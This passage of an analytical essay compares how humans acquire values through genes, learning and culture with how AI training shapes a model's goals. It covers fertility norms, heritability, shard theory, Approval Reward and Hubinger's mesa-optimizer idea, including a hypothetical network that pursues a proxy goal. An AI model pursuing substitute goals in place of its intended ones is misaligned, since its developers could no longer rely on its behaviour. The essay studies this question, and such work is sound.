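Lesley Newson, Richerson and colleagues think the change in who talks to whom matters more. Relatives, unlike friends, have a genetic stake in each other's children. As people move away from relatives for school and work, they hear less encouragement to have children. In *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (2006), Newson, Postmes and colleagues asked 379 women to read a story in which the childless Nicola asks the older Barbara whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in some versions and a friend in others. Each participant wrote Barbara's reply and then gave her own opinion.

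When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about a quarter as high among women who had played her mother as among those who had played her friend. In easier circumstances, the odds were about twice as high among those who had played her mother, but that difference could have been due to chance. The role made no detectable difference to the written advice, which is what a real daughter or friend would hear. The firmest result is therefore that women playing the mother were more wary of a birth in hard times, which is only half of what the hypothesis requires.

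Newson and colleagues also built a model in which parents lean slightly towards teaching a large-family norm and other adults towards a small-family one. If the two leanings are equally strong and natural selection plays no part, the share of people with the large-family norm settles at parents' share of influence. If each leaning changes what a learner picks up 10% of the time, and people with the large-family norm raise 10% more children, then reducing parents' influence from 90% to 30% eventually lowers the norm from 95% of the population to 54%. After three generations, though, the norm is still at 81%, and many real declines were faster. The model's decline would be faster if the leanings were stronger or people changed their minds several times in a lifetime.

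Contact with relatives does seem to matter, but perhaps because relatives help with childcare. In *Family and Fertility*, Mathews and Sear (2013) followed British women who had one child. They were more likely to have a second if relatives looked after the first, or if they had more close relatives whom they contacted most days. Dutch women surveyed for *Do Data from Large Personal Networks Support Cultural Evolutionary Ideas* (Stulp and Barrett, 2021) said that 54% of the blood relatives in their networks could help with childcare, compared with 37% of their friends. But they could talk about having children with only 26% of those relatives, compared with 41% of friends. Women with more relatives in their networks felt only slightly more pressure from their parents to have children.

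### Is culture drifting?

Natural selection might reverse the decline, because people who want large families leave more children. In a model by Kolk and colleagues that Colleran describes, large families take over if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences. Small families last only if new ways of life that favour them keep appearing and children often choose differently from their parents. In practice, children often have much larger or smaller families than their parents did. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites an early study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Even at 0.21, a woman whose mother had two more children than average would typically have only about 0.4 more than average. Lasting rises in birth rates have been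 rare, according to *Downside of Fertility*, and Romania's sudden ban on most abortions in 1966 produced only a brief one.

Hanson thinks low fertility is a symptom of a larger problem, which he calls cultural drift. He argued this in 2024, in an essay for Quillette and in a talk that *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes. In his view, selection between cultures did more to keep customs useful than selection within them, just as selection between species matters more than selection within one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes what has changed. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then largely into a single culture shared by the world's elites. With peace, health and wealth, cultures now rarely die out. Activists push through large changes for reasons that have little to do with survival, while the world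 also changes fast. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect.

Hanson is right that a custom can now do a society a lot of harm without destroying it. But "drift" is a poor name for the fertility decline. Random drift would raise family size in some societies and lower it in others, but it has fallen almost everywhere, which suggests a shared bias or shared incentives. Selection between cultures may also have shifted to a different measure of success rather than weakened. Societies still compete for wealth, migrants and imitators, and in some models that Colleran lists, small families spread because the groups that adopt them do better in this competition. Waring and Wood expect groups to matter more in future. The forecast that the Amish will inherit the world assumes that their children will keep the same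 customs for centuries while the group grows enormously and has to find new land and new kinds of work.

Even if Hanson's forecast is right, it doesn't settle which customs people should want, because a culture could survive for a thousand years by keeping its daughters out of school.

### The contraception argument

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, often use birth control as a warning. Nate Soares gives a well-known version in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than an interest in genes. Their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but instead of pursuing it, they invented condoms. Soares concludes that an AI's good behaviour in training could likewise be shallow and fail once the AI becomes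 much more capable.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that humans are a great success by evolution's own standard, genetic fitness, and estimates that they score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations that had died out, and we don't. In other species, too, many individuals have no offspring, and selection depends on some failing to reproduce, so the number of people without children isn't evidence against human success.

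A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but which makes the whole species reproduce slightly less, will spread even as the population shrinks. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans score well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre replied that most of the selection that built human brains took place within the species, and that no search could ever be said to go wrong if one could see an extreme outcome and then declare it the goal all along.

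They continued the argument in TekhneMakre and Cannell (2023), *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre thinks technology increased the human population as a side effect of giving people power, so what people do when free to choose is better evidence. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could easily raise another child avoid conceiving. If people keep gaining power and keep their present aims, their genes may eventually do very badly. Cannell considers this circular because it uses a forecast of failure as evidence of failure. TekhneMakre answers that people's stated intentions are evidence that already exists.

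Both eventually narrowed their claims. TekhneMakre stopped using "misaligned" for evolution, because evolution has no plans that anyone could betray, and proposed "selection-misaligned" for a planner that emerged from selection for one thing but pursues another. Cannell accepted that the comparison with a whole population fails if a single AI takes over the world, which would be like one medieval person remaking the world by magic. Cannell put the chance that human genes would still do reasonably well at 50% to 90%, and called that a high risk of doom.

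Cannell's figures show that brains with aims of their own haven't ruined human reproduction so far, but not that people aim at reproduction. TekhneMakre has the stronger argument on that narrower point.

### Drives, culture or both

This debate is mostly about two levels, natural selection and the brains it built. But farming, sanitation and medicine caused much of human population growth, and people learn all of these from one another. The success Cannell describes is therefore partly due to culture. So is the decline in births that Soares's side points to, which happened within a few generations, much too fast for genes to have caused it. Contraception is much older than this decline. Cannell notes that something like the condom existed at least 5,000 years ago, and families stayed large for most of that time.

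People may use contraception for quite different reasons, and figures on its use don't distinguish between them. A man who wants sex and has never wanted children fits Soares's account, because his evolved sex drive no longer leads to children. A couple in a three-bedroom house might like a third child but believe that every child needs a separate bedroom. That belief, an example from Newson and colleagues, came from other people. A woman who puts off children until she becomes a partner in a law firm may be acting on an evolved desire for status in a culture that awards status for careers.

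The Amish and Hutterites help somewhat to separate these causes. Their evolved drives are presumably the same as their neighbours', yet they have many more children, so norms must make a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because people who dislike that life can leave. Norms also spread partly through evolved habits of learning, such as copying admired people, so even a cultural explanation involves genes.

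Treating culture as a third level also changes what counts as failure. A childless teacher whose pupils adopt her ambitions has low genetic fitness but high cultural fitness. Describing her as a misaligned product of natural selection leaves out cultural transmission, which also shaped her, through people who had themselves learned from others, and which has a different measure of success. A taste for sugar would be a clearer example for Soares, because children like sweets without being taught, although people had to learn from one another how to refine sugar.

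## Where do a person's values come from?

A hypothetical girl, Meera, grows up in a family that never eats meat. Her genes gave her a liking for fat and salt, a sensitivity to praise and ridicule, and a tendency to copy some people more readily than others, but they contain nothing about vegetarianism. By age four she has learned from her grandmother that meat is dirty. At nine she eats fried chicken at a friend's house, loves it, and gets scolded at home. At twenty she lives alone in a distant city, where nobody would find out what she ate. She reads about how farmers keep chickens and decides that she wouldn't eat one even if her whole family started eating meat.

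Frying chicken still smells good to her because of a drive, an inborn tendency to find something pleasant or unpleasant. Her family's ban on meat is a norm, a rule of behavior that members of a group enforce on each other. Her concern for chickens is a value she endorses on reflection, meaning she wants to keep it. Drives, norms and endorsed values can conflict. She might give in to the smell and feel ashamed, or follow a dress code at work that she thinks is silly.

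Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* distinguishes people who follow a norm mainly because of an outside incentive from those who have internalized the rule and respond to the rule itself. If Meera avoided chicken at ten only because of the scolding, she would have eaten it whenever her grandmother was away. At twenty she no longer faces scolding and still avoids it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a central idea in this research is that human minds contain some kind of system for norms. Psychologists disagree about whether this system evolved specifically for norms or whether ordinary learning is enough to produce it.

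### Norms in different societies

The best-known evidence that culture affects ideas of fairness comes from the ultimatum game. One player receives a sum of money and offers a share to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If not, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer, so the first player could safely offer almost nothing.

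Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies around 2000. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and worked more with people outside the family. A player's age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers.

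Fifteen societies is a small sample for this comparison, and players may have treated the game like a familiar exchange from home. The game also can't show whether people endorse the norm they are following. But genes seem unlikely to explain offers that varied with how people make a living.

These differences seem to develop from middle childhood onwards. Bailey House and colleagues gave children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, from Los Angeles to the forests of Central Africa, a choice between keeping two treats and sharing them with another child. Younger children behaved much alike in every society, and became less generous as they got older. Older children's choices increasingly resembled those of the adults around them, and so differed more between societies.

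Children enforce norms well before that. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues taught two- and three-year-olds an invented game called "daxing". A puppet then said it would dax, but did something else. The three-year-olds in particular objected, and some told the puppet how the game should go. They objected much less if the puppet did the same thing without claiming to play. The mistake hurt nobody, and the children got nothing for correcting it. They seemed to treat the way an adult did something as the way one ought to do it, as with the useless steps that children copy when opening puzzle boxes.

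Customs can also outlast a move to another country. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to study women aged 30 to 40 who were born in America to immigrant families. The women had more children if their families came from countries with higher birth rates in 1950, and worked more if their families came from countries where more women had jobs. They all lived under American laws and in the American economy. Birth rates change too fast for inherited genes to be a likely explanation.

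### Twins

Researchers usually estimate the effect of genes on values by comparing twins. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins are only as genetically similar as other siblings. Suppose identical twins' answers to a questionnaire about religion correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, which means genetic differences account for 40% of the variation between people in that group. Researchers attribute the rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.2, to the environment that twins share, such as their home. The remaining 0.4 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including careless answers. The method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the answers.

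A 2015 analysis of nearly all the twin studies published since 1958, covering more than 14 million pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49 across almost 18,000 traits. Values are broadly similar. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated in 2005 that genes accounted for about half of the variation in how conservative American twins were, but only 14% in which party they identified with. The shared environment mattered much more for party. Genes may affect how a person feels about strangers or punishment, while family has more influence on which party they identify with.

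The effect of genes also changes with age. Peter Hatemi and colleagues found no clear genetic influence on political attitudes among children and teenagers, whose views increasingly reflected their shared environment. They did find a sizeable genetic influence among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home.

### What heritability leaves out

It is tempting to read a heritability of 0.5 as saying that genes cause half of a person's values and culture the other half. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, explain why this is wrong. In the simplest case, heritability is

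V_G/(V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the variation that comes from genetic differences and V_E is the variation that comes from differences in environment. If both are 4, heritability is 0.5. If a government then gives every child the same schooling and V_E falls to 1, heritability rises to 0.8, although nobody's genes have changed.

Twins' reading and spelling scores in Sweden and Norway became much more heritable once the children started school. Heritability was 0.33 in kindergarten, before reading lessons began, and 0.79 after the first year of school. In Australia, where lessons start a year earlier and are compulsory in kindergarten, it was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 a year later. Before school, Scandinavian children's scores depended heavily on how much their parents had taught them. Once they all had lessons, their parents' teaching mattered less, and genetic differences accounted for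 most of the remaining variation in scores.

Culture can also hide the effects of genes. Pale skin raises the risk of skin cancer in a sunny country, but much less if everybody wears sunscreen and a hat. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore expect the heritability of skin cancer to fall as those habits spread, and to rise where people start using tanning salons. Similarly, a woman's own inclinations make little difference to the size of her family where everyone must marry young and have many children. The heritability of family size in the United States rose in the middle of the twentieth century, probably because a wider range of choices had become acceptable.

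The problem is worse for values that everyone in a study holds. If every twin in a Swedish sample thinks girls should go to school, there is no variation to divide up, and the study can't detect the culture that taught them this. About 94% of the twin pairs in the 2015 analysis came from Western populations, so the studies compare people from fairly similar cultures. A small effect of the shared environment means differences between homes in such a society matter little. It doesn't show how the same children would have turned out if they had grown up in Lamalera.

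Heritability estimates can also be too high. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman showed in 1973 that when children learn a trait from their parents, a model that includes only genes will overestimate the trait's heritability.

### Can genes specify a value?

Alignment researchers have had a separate debate about how genes could affect values at all. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which treats a person's values as a large collection of "shards", or learned tendencies that activate in particular situations. A child who enjoys juice becomes more likely to do whatever led to juice last time, and many such tendencies build up over the years. On this view, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits and a brain that learns, and most of the content of a person's values comes from experience.

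Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that genes can't directly attach feelings to concepts a person learns. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They would like to attach a reward to the part of its network that represents trees, but before training they can't know where that part will be. The same problem arises in the brain. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and the cells involved differ from one person to the next, so genes can't carry instructions for wiring those cells to fear. Genes can wire responses to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, for example, are in predictable places. They could therefore build a circuit that responds to a cute face with pleasure, but Turner thinks they couldn't build one that responds to the thought of cheating on a partner.

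Turner doubts that a concept ends up in roughly the same place in everybody's brain, because people born blind develop very different brain areas. If caring about others depended on a circuit that required the concept of a person to be in the usual place, it would fail in people born blind, yet they care about others too. Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several concepts of this kind at about 3%.

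That seems too confident, because genes may not need to encode the location in advance. One reader of Turner's essay gave imprinting as an example. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. The inborn detector only has to be good enough to start the learning, though it is crude enough that goslings sometimes attach themselves to people. Another reader pointed out that bodies had systems for regulating hunger and danger long before they had complex brains. When someone recognises a lion, the body reacts, and the brain senses that reaction. Genes can guide what the brain learns to seek or avoid through such internal signals.

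The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized shard theory more broadly in *The heritability of human values* (2022), calling it a relatively "blank slate" theory. Miller argued that if genes supplied only a few crude rewards, political and religious values shouldn't be heritable, and heritability should fall as people gain experience, but for many traits it rises. Miller also thought that Turner and Pope had misunderstood evolution. Gene variants spread when they happened to build a better heart or spine, and genes never had to locate the finished organ to build it. A fear of death could have evolved the same way.

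Pope replied that he had always assumed genes explain about half of the variation in values, and that shard theory was about how they do it. Turner agreed that evolution could favour brains that tend to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes could specify a circuit that is active exactly when a person thinks about death. Another reader contrasted the fear of death with blinking. Babies can blink from birth, and the same genetic instructions build the reflex in each of them, but they don't fear death in the abstract, or want banknotes, until they have learned a good deal about the world.

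Basketball shows how both sides can be right. Genes make some teenagers tall, and tall teenagers get picked for the team, win games and hear applause, so some come to love the sport. A twin study would probably find that love of basketball is heritable, although the game was only invented in 1891. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes used a similar argument to explain why heritability rises with age. A girl whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas attractive can't adopt them while she is too sheltered to hear them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across them.

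Miller's evidence therefore rules out a theory in which genes hardly matter, but not the one Turner and Pope say they hold. Miller has a point about the word "learned", though. If nearly all children in normal surroundings end up with the same concern, evolution may have shaped the process to produce it, even though every child has to learn something along the way.

### The wish for approval

Social status is a difficult case for Turner. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution gave humans status as an abstract goal, which they use their full intelligence to pursue in very different surroundings. A professor and a seal hunter gain status in such different ways that no fixed sight or sound could identify it.

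Byrnes has proposed how genes could produce this motive without access to the concept of status. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he suggested that a small circuit deep in the brain responds to other people's feelings. *Social drives 2* (2025) describes one of its effects, which he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. The response depends partly on bodily arousal, which eye contact raises, so it starts with a signal that a circuit built by genes can detect. Everything else, including what the admired person approves of, comes from the surroundings. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

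The philosophical paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also argues that approval and disapproval spread norms by acting as reward and punishment. On its own, this would explain only why people behave well while somebody is watching. Byrnes adds that imagining another person's reaction gives a faint version of the same reward, and guesses that people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. The habit would explain why people can keep following a rule they learned from a scolding even when they are alone.

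It would also explain much of what people endorse. Suppose a man likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who love the outdoors, he will probably see walking as what he really wants and reading as a weakness. With bookish friends, he would probably think the reverse. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that most of the desires people consider truly their own are ones that would impress their friends and idols. Meera's decision about chickens may then owe a lot to the people she met at university. Her reflection would still be real, but culture would have influenced the standard she used.

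A reader objected that a wish for approval explains why people follow norms but not why they punish those who break them, since punishing earns approval only if people already take it as a sign of good values. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as a sister insisting on sushi when they want pizza. Everyone learns from this that anger at an act is a sign of disliking it. Someone who wants to impress a friend can then show anger at whatever the friend dislikes. This could explain why teenagers mock people for wearing the wrong jeans, but it is less clear that it explains why three-year-olds correct a puppet that breaks a rule.

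Approval Reward explains a great deal, perhaps too much, with one mechanism. If a rebel who defies everyone around her is really seeking a film character's approval, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. Byrnes also acknowledges that nobody has yet identified some of the brain cells it requires. The best test might be to change whose approval a person imagines. One reader, who had been selfless to an unhealthy degree, reported deliberately replacing the usual imagined judge with a fictional character and then starting to feel proud of selfish acts. Byrnes's theory would predict this, though a single anecdote is weak evidence.

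### Values in words

Some alignment writers think values are mainly concepts people learn through language. A child hears "fair", "cruel" and "honour" in thousands of sentences and learns what each word goes with, including praise or disgust. People later use these concepts to plan and to persuade themselves to do things. Inborn drives affect these values only loosely, especially in rich countries, where most people are rarely hungry or cold, so their drives leave many choices open.

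This view fits the fact that a book can change someone's values in a week, as happened to Meera, although it gives the reader no food or approval. People also sincerely profess values they don't act on, which is easier to understand if words and habits come from partly separate kinds of learning. The view explains motivation less well. Someone can use the word "cruel" correctly and not mind being cruel, so learning the concept isn't enough to make a person care about it. Drives or the approval of others may make it matter to them.

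### The same culture, a different learner

If values form in this way, the same culture will affect different learners differently. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Heritability* remembered older children in the neighbourhood making up a story about a man who kidnapped children. The reader, an anxious child, begged to move house and as an adult traced some remaining anxiety to the episode, but assumed that most of the other children soon forgot the story.

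Sociopaths are a more extreme case. Byrnes thinks they have unusually low bodily arousal and therefore feel little or no reward from approval. They grow up among the same norms as other people and can learn them very well, but mainly as facts about how others behave. For example, most people find it somewhat humiliating to beg for pity, but a sociopath may see it as just a method that works. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, which is why a society can usually cope with the rest.

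Byrnes expects that an AI trained by reinforcement learning would resemble the sociopath in this respect unless its designers gave it something like Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models are harder to judge because they imitate people, and Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they cared about approval. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that raising an AI like a child would give it a child's values, because upbringing depends on drives that a human child is born with.

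## Which part of AI training is like culture?

Researchers compare training an AI to several of the processes that form a person, including raising a child. In the evolution comparison, training corresponds to natural selection, and the trained model corresponds to the brain that selection produced. The lifetime comparison treats training as one person's learning from birth to adulthood. The culture comparison covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from what earlier people wrote. The lineage comparison covers several models, each of which receives text, written rules and outputs from the ones before it.

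| | Evolution | Lifetime | Culture | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner inherits | People: genes. AI: a network's weights | People: genes. AI: program code | People: speech, customs, tools. AI: mostly text | People: genes and customs. AI: text, rules, outputs, sometimes weights |
| How much information passes | People: under a gigabyte. AI: 140 gigabytes in a mid-sized model | People: decades of experience. AI: trillions of words | People: under a billion words. AI: trillions | People: what each generation manages to learn. AI: up to an exact copy |
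| What selects | People: births and deaths. AI: an error score | People: pleasure, pain, approval. AI: error scores and rewards | People: learners choose whom to copy. AI: developers choose the text | People: descendants and imitators. AI: developers and customers |
| Whether the learner persists | People: each body dies. AI: one network changes throughout training | People: they learn until death. AI: weights usually stay fixed after release | People: they learn until death. AI: as for a lifetime | People: every child starts afresh. AI: a new model can start from an old one |
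| Whether the outer process has foresight | People: none. AI: some | People: only in parents and teachers. AI: some | People: a little. AI: developers choose text on purpose | People: very little. AI: companies plan successors |

### Evolution and the mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues supplied the terms for comparing AI training with evolution. They call the training procedure, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer. If the resulting network itself searches for plans that score well on some objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Programmers write only the base optimizer's objective, so the mesa-optimizer's can differ from it.

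Suppose programmers train a network to reach the doors in a set of mazes, and every door is red. Heading for red things earns the same score as heading for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network may navigate expertly to the furniture instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect such substitutes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out why it should eat or keep friends, and would avoid stubbing a toe only after realising that the injury slightly lowered its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Real children don't need this reasoning to avoid stubbing a toe, because it hurts. When a training task is complicated, gradient descent may likewise favour a network that pursues convenient substitutes for the score.

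Evolution shows that selection for one thing can build minds that want other things, because this has happened at least once. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because natural selection and gradient descent shape minds in such different ways. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits of information, so it holds roughly three quarters of a gigabyte. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes can therefore specify how a brain grows and learns, but not most of what it comes to contain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly.

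Hubinger and colleagues mention this bottleneck. Early humans could not have learned that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard, so a wish to spread it would have had to be inborn, along with some idea of what DNA is. Hubinger and colleagues' vocabulary has no obvious place for culture, and the researcher Jan Kulveit has remarked that brain and culture are not related as base optimizer and mesa-optimizer.

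*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the simpler objection that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. This alone does little to weaken the argument, because the essay accepts that genetic fitness can be treated as if it were a training score. Evolution's lack of foresight matters more. Developers who see a network heading for red furniture can add blue doors to the next round of training, but natural selection can't make that kind of planned correction.

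### A single lifetime

Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that to understand how an AI will get its values, we should study how people learn rather than how they evolved. Natural selection affected people's values only by adjusting the learning machinery and reward circuits that turn each person's experiences into values. Pope said that if we already know a person's learning machinery, reward circuits and surroundings, knowing their evolutionary history doesn't help us predict what they will care about.

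Pope also thought human learning offered far more evidence than evolution. Billions of people have grown up, and scientists can observe the process and experiment on it, whereas the human species evolved only once, in conditions that nobody knows in detail. He roughly estimated that 60% of the evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals comes from human learning, 4% from evolution, and the rest from other fields. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning itself.

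Pope argues that evolution could not have selected for caring about genetic fitness. Selection needs variation, and no early human had the idea of genetic fitness, so none could value it more than another. People do come to value things they can easily form an idea of. Someone who grows up loving dogs, for example, probably won't want a future without them, even after gaining great power. A language model can form ideas of honesty and kindness more easily than an early human could form the idea of genetic fitness, because its training text constantly mentions them, though it mentions fraud too.

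Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure but also kill a member of their family. Most people wouldn't press it, so a lifetime of learning doesn't produce a person who pursues reward above all. The lifetime comparison therefore contains a mismatch between reward and values too, though most people are glad of this one.

Pope built on Steven Byrnes, who set out the parallel in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. The genome corresponds to the program code, growing up corresponds to the training run, the adult corresponds to the trained model, and engineers take the place of natural selection.

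Byrnes also identified where current language models differ from this picture. A person who knows that demand usually falls when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage, can reconcile the two and build on the result for years. GPT-3, an early language model, could change its weights in response only during training. In *The space of minds* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes a model in use as something that starts up from fixed weights, processes its text and then stops. Developers can train a model again, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the largest models cost so much to train that this happens only at long intervals.

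The billions of human examples are also less varied than they sound, because almost all of those people had similar reward circuits and were raised by other people. Pope's formula includes culture, but only as part of a person's "surroundings". The same baby would have grown up with very different skills and norms among the Netsilik than in Franklin's England. Finding the counterpart of that difference in AI requires distinguishing between what a learner gets from other people and what it learns on its own.

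### Do people learn by imitation?

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children, like language models, first imitate people and later learn from experience. Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Psychologists have found basic processes in animals for prediction and for trial and error, he said, but none for imitation. He added that animals such as squirrels do without school, which is an exception and comes late in human learning.

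Patel answered with Joseph Henrich's view that young seal hunters have to copy their elders before they can make their own adjustments. Sutton agreed, but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to know what lets people, unlike squirrels, build semiconductors and go to the moon. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* concluded that the two had talked past each other, since one was thinking of an infant and the other of a scientist.

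Sutton underrates imitation. Franklin's crew could predict and learn by trial and error, and they still died. But Sutton has a point about how people copy, because a boy who watches a harpoon thrust sees it from the outside and must still discover by practising what his own arm should do. Cecilia Heyes argues that babies even have to learn how to imitate.

A language model in pretraining has an easier task than a child learning by imitation. After every guess, the training procedure supplies the exact word that came next, in the same form the model has to produce. The model also needs no motive to imitate, because pretraining pushes it towards whatever the text contains, while children copy people they admire or people who have something they want. Pretraining is therefore a purer case of imitation than anything in a human childhood.

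### What pretraining passes on

Karpathy nevertheless compares pretraining with evolution. Animals are born with a lot built in, so a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they get a capable starting point by training a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy therefore called pretraining "crappy evolution" when he spoke to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, another interview from 2025.

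Patel objected that evolution supplies only an algorithm for finding knowledge, since DNA has no room for more, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy granted that the objection had force, but answered that pretraining does two separate things. It gives a model knowledge, and it also develops circuits for learning from the model's input. Learning this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. For example, a model trained for the purpose can see several pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, work out the line and complete the next pair. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving ability, because he suspects that models rely on memorized knowledge.

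In people, knowledge comes largely from culture and the ability to learn largely from genes, though Heyes would attribute some of both to culture. Pretraining produces both with one procedure, from the same text. Patel's objection is therefore a good reason to reject evolution as a complete description of pretraining, but it doesn't show that culture is one.

Culture is the better comparison for the content. Patel mentions that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 70 years would get through about 770 million, so the model's text would fill nearly 15,000 such lifetimes. But the text covers only what people have put into words. A reader can learn from a written account why a hunter ties feather down over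 a breathing hole, but not how the harpoon should feel in the hand.

A model retains little of each passage it is trained on. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 can store about 0.07 bits per token of training text. In use, the same model takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it processes, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not understanding, but they fit Karpathy's description of a model's knowledge as a hazy recollection. A model usually has to reconstruct its training text, as singers do with a half-remembered tune, although it may reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appeared often enough.

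A perfect predictor would behave like a random copier in Boyd and Richerson's models, because it would produce each custom as often as it appears in the text. It wouldn't favour the majority, the successful or the admired. Any such preference has to come from the choice of text or from later training. In human culture, learners do most of the choosing about what to copy. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that children explore and ask questions, which a model that only imitates a fixed body of text can't do. Developers deliberately choose the text for it, for instance by removing spam or adding more mathematics.

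The culture comparison is weakest on drives and the body. Gwern doubts that a body's senses matter much for intelligence. People who are deaf or blind often reason normally, and a picture seems to contain about as much information as a few hundred or thousand tokens. This is decent evidence about intelligence but weak evidence about values. A blind child still gets hungry, feels pain and minds when a friend is cross, so we can't learn from blind people what would happen to a learner who never felt any of these.

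Meera learned from her grandmother that meat is dirty, and a scolding made the rule matter to her. A model can be trained on the same rule many times without feeling hungry for chicken or ashamed of eating it. Karpathy says three other pressures shape models: imitating human text, earning rewards on set tasks, and pleasing the average user. Developers choose the tasks and decide how much users' approval counts, so they partly design even the closest thing a model has to drives.

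### The reader or the library

All of this assumes that the model is in the position of the child. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model is more like writing, print or a library than like a person who absorbs culture. Like them, it lets people use what others have found out. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model has summarised, and with the workers who rated its answers. People imagine an agent behind the words because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

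They also compare models with markets. A price condenses many facts about mines, factories and customers into one figure that a buyer can use without knowing those facts, but it omits others, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. A model condenses a body of text in a similar way and is least accurate about whatever is rare in it. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between minds, as printing did. Language models plainly qualify, and a popular chatbot resembles a single teacher with an enormous number of pupils.

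The further claim, that models are not agents, is harder to accept. One argument for it was that models can only pass on existing knowledge. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) described them as useful for finding what people already know but "not innovators themselves", and Farrell and colleagues wrote that without innovation there would be no point to imitation. This argument is now much weaker, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Companies also use models to carry out long tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last, so the models have to decide what to do next, which a library never does.

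A model can transmit culture and also be a learner. An old hunter teaches techniques to the boys in the camp, but he also learned those techniques from somebody and goes hunting himself. Farrell and colleagues describe well what models do for the people who consult them, and they are right that the knowledge came from human authors. Their comparison of models to printing presses is less helpful for predicting how a model will act, because models, unlike printing presses, have to be trained to be honest.

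*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks whether a model could explain its own discoveries well enough for people to build on them, a question that falls between the two views. Human knowledge accumulates only if people both find new things and pass them on reliably, so a program that wins at a game by a method nobody can follow has innovated without adding much to culture.

### Models as a lineage

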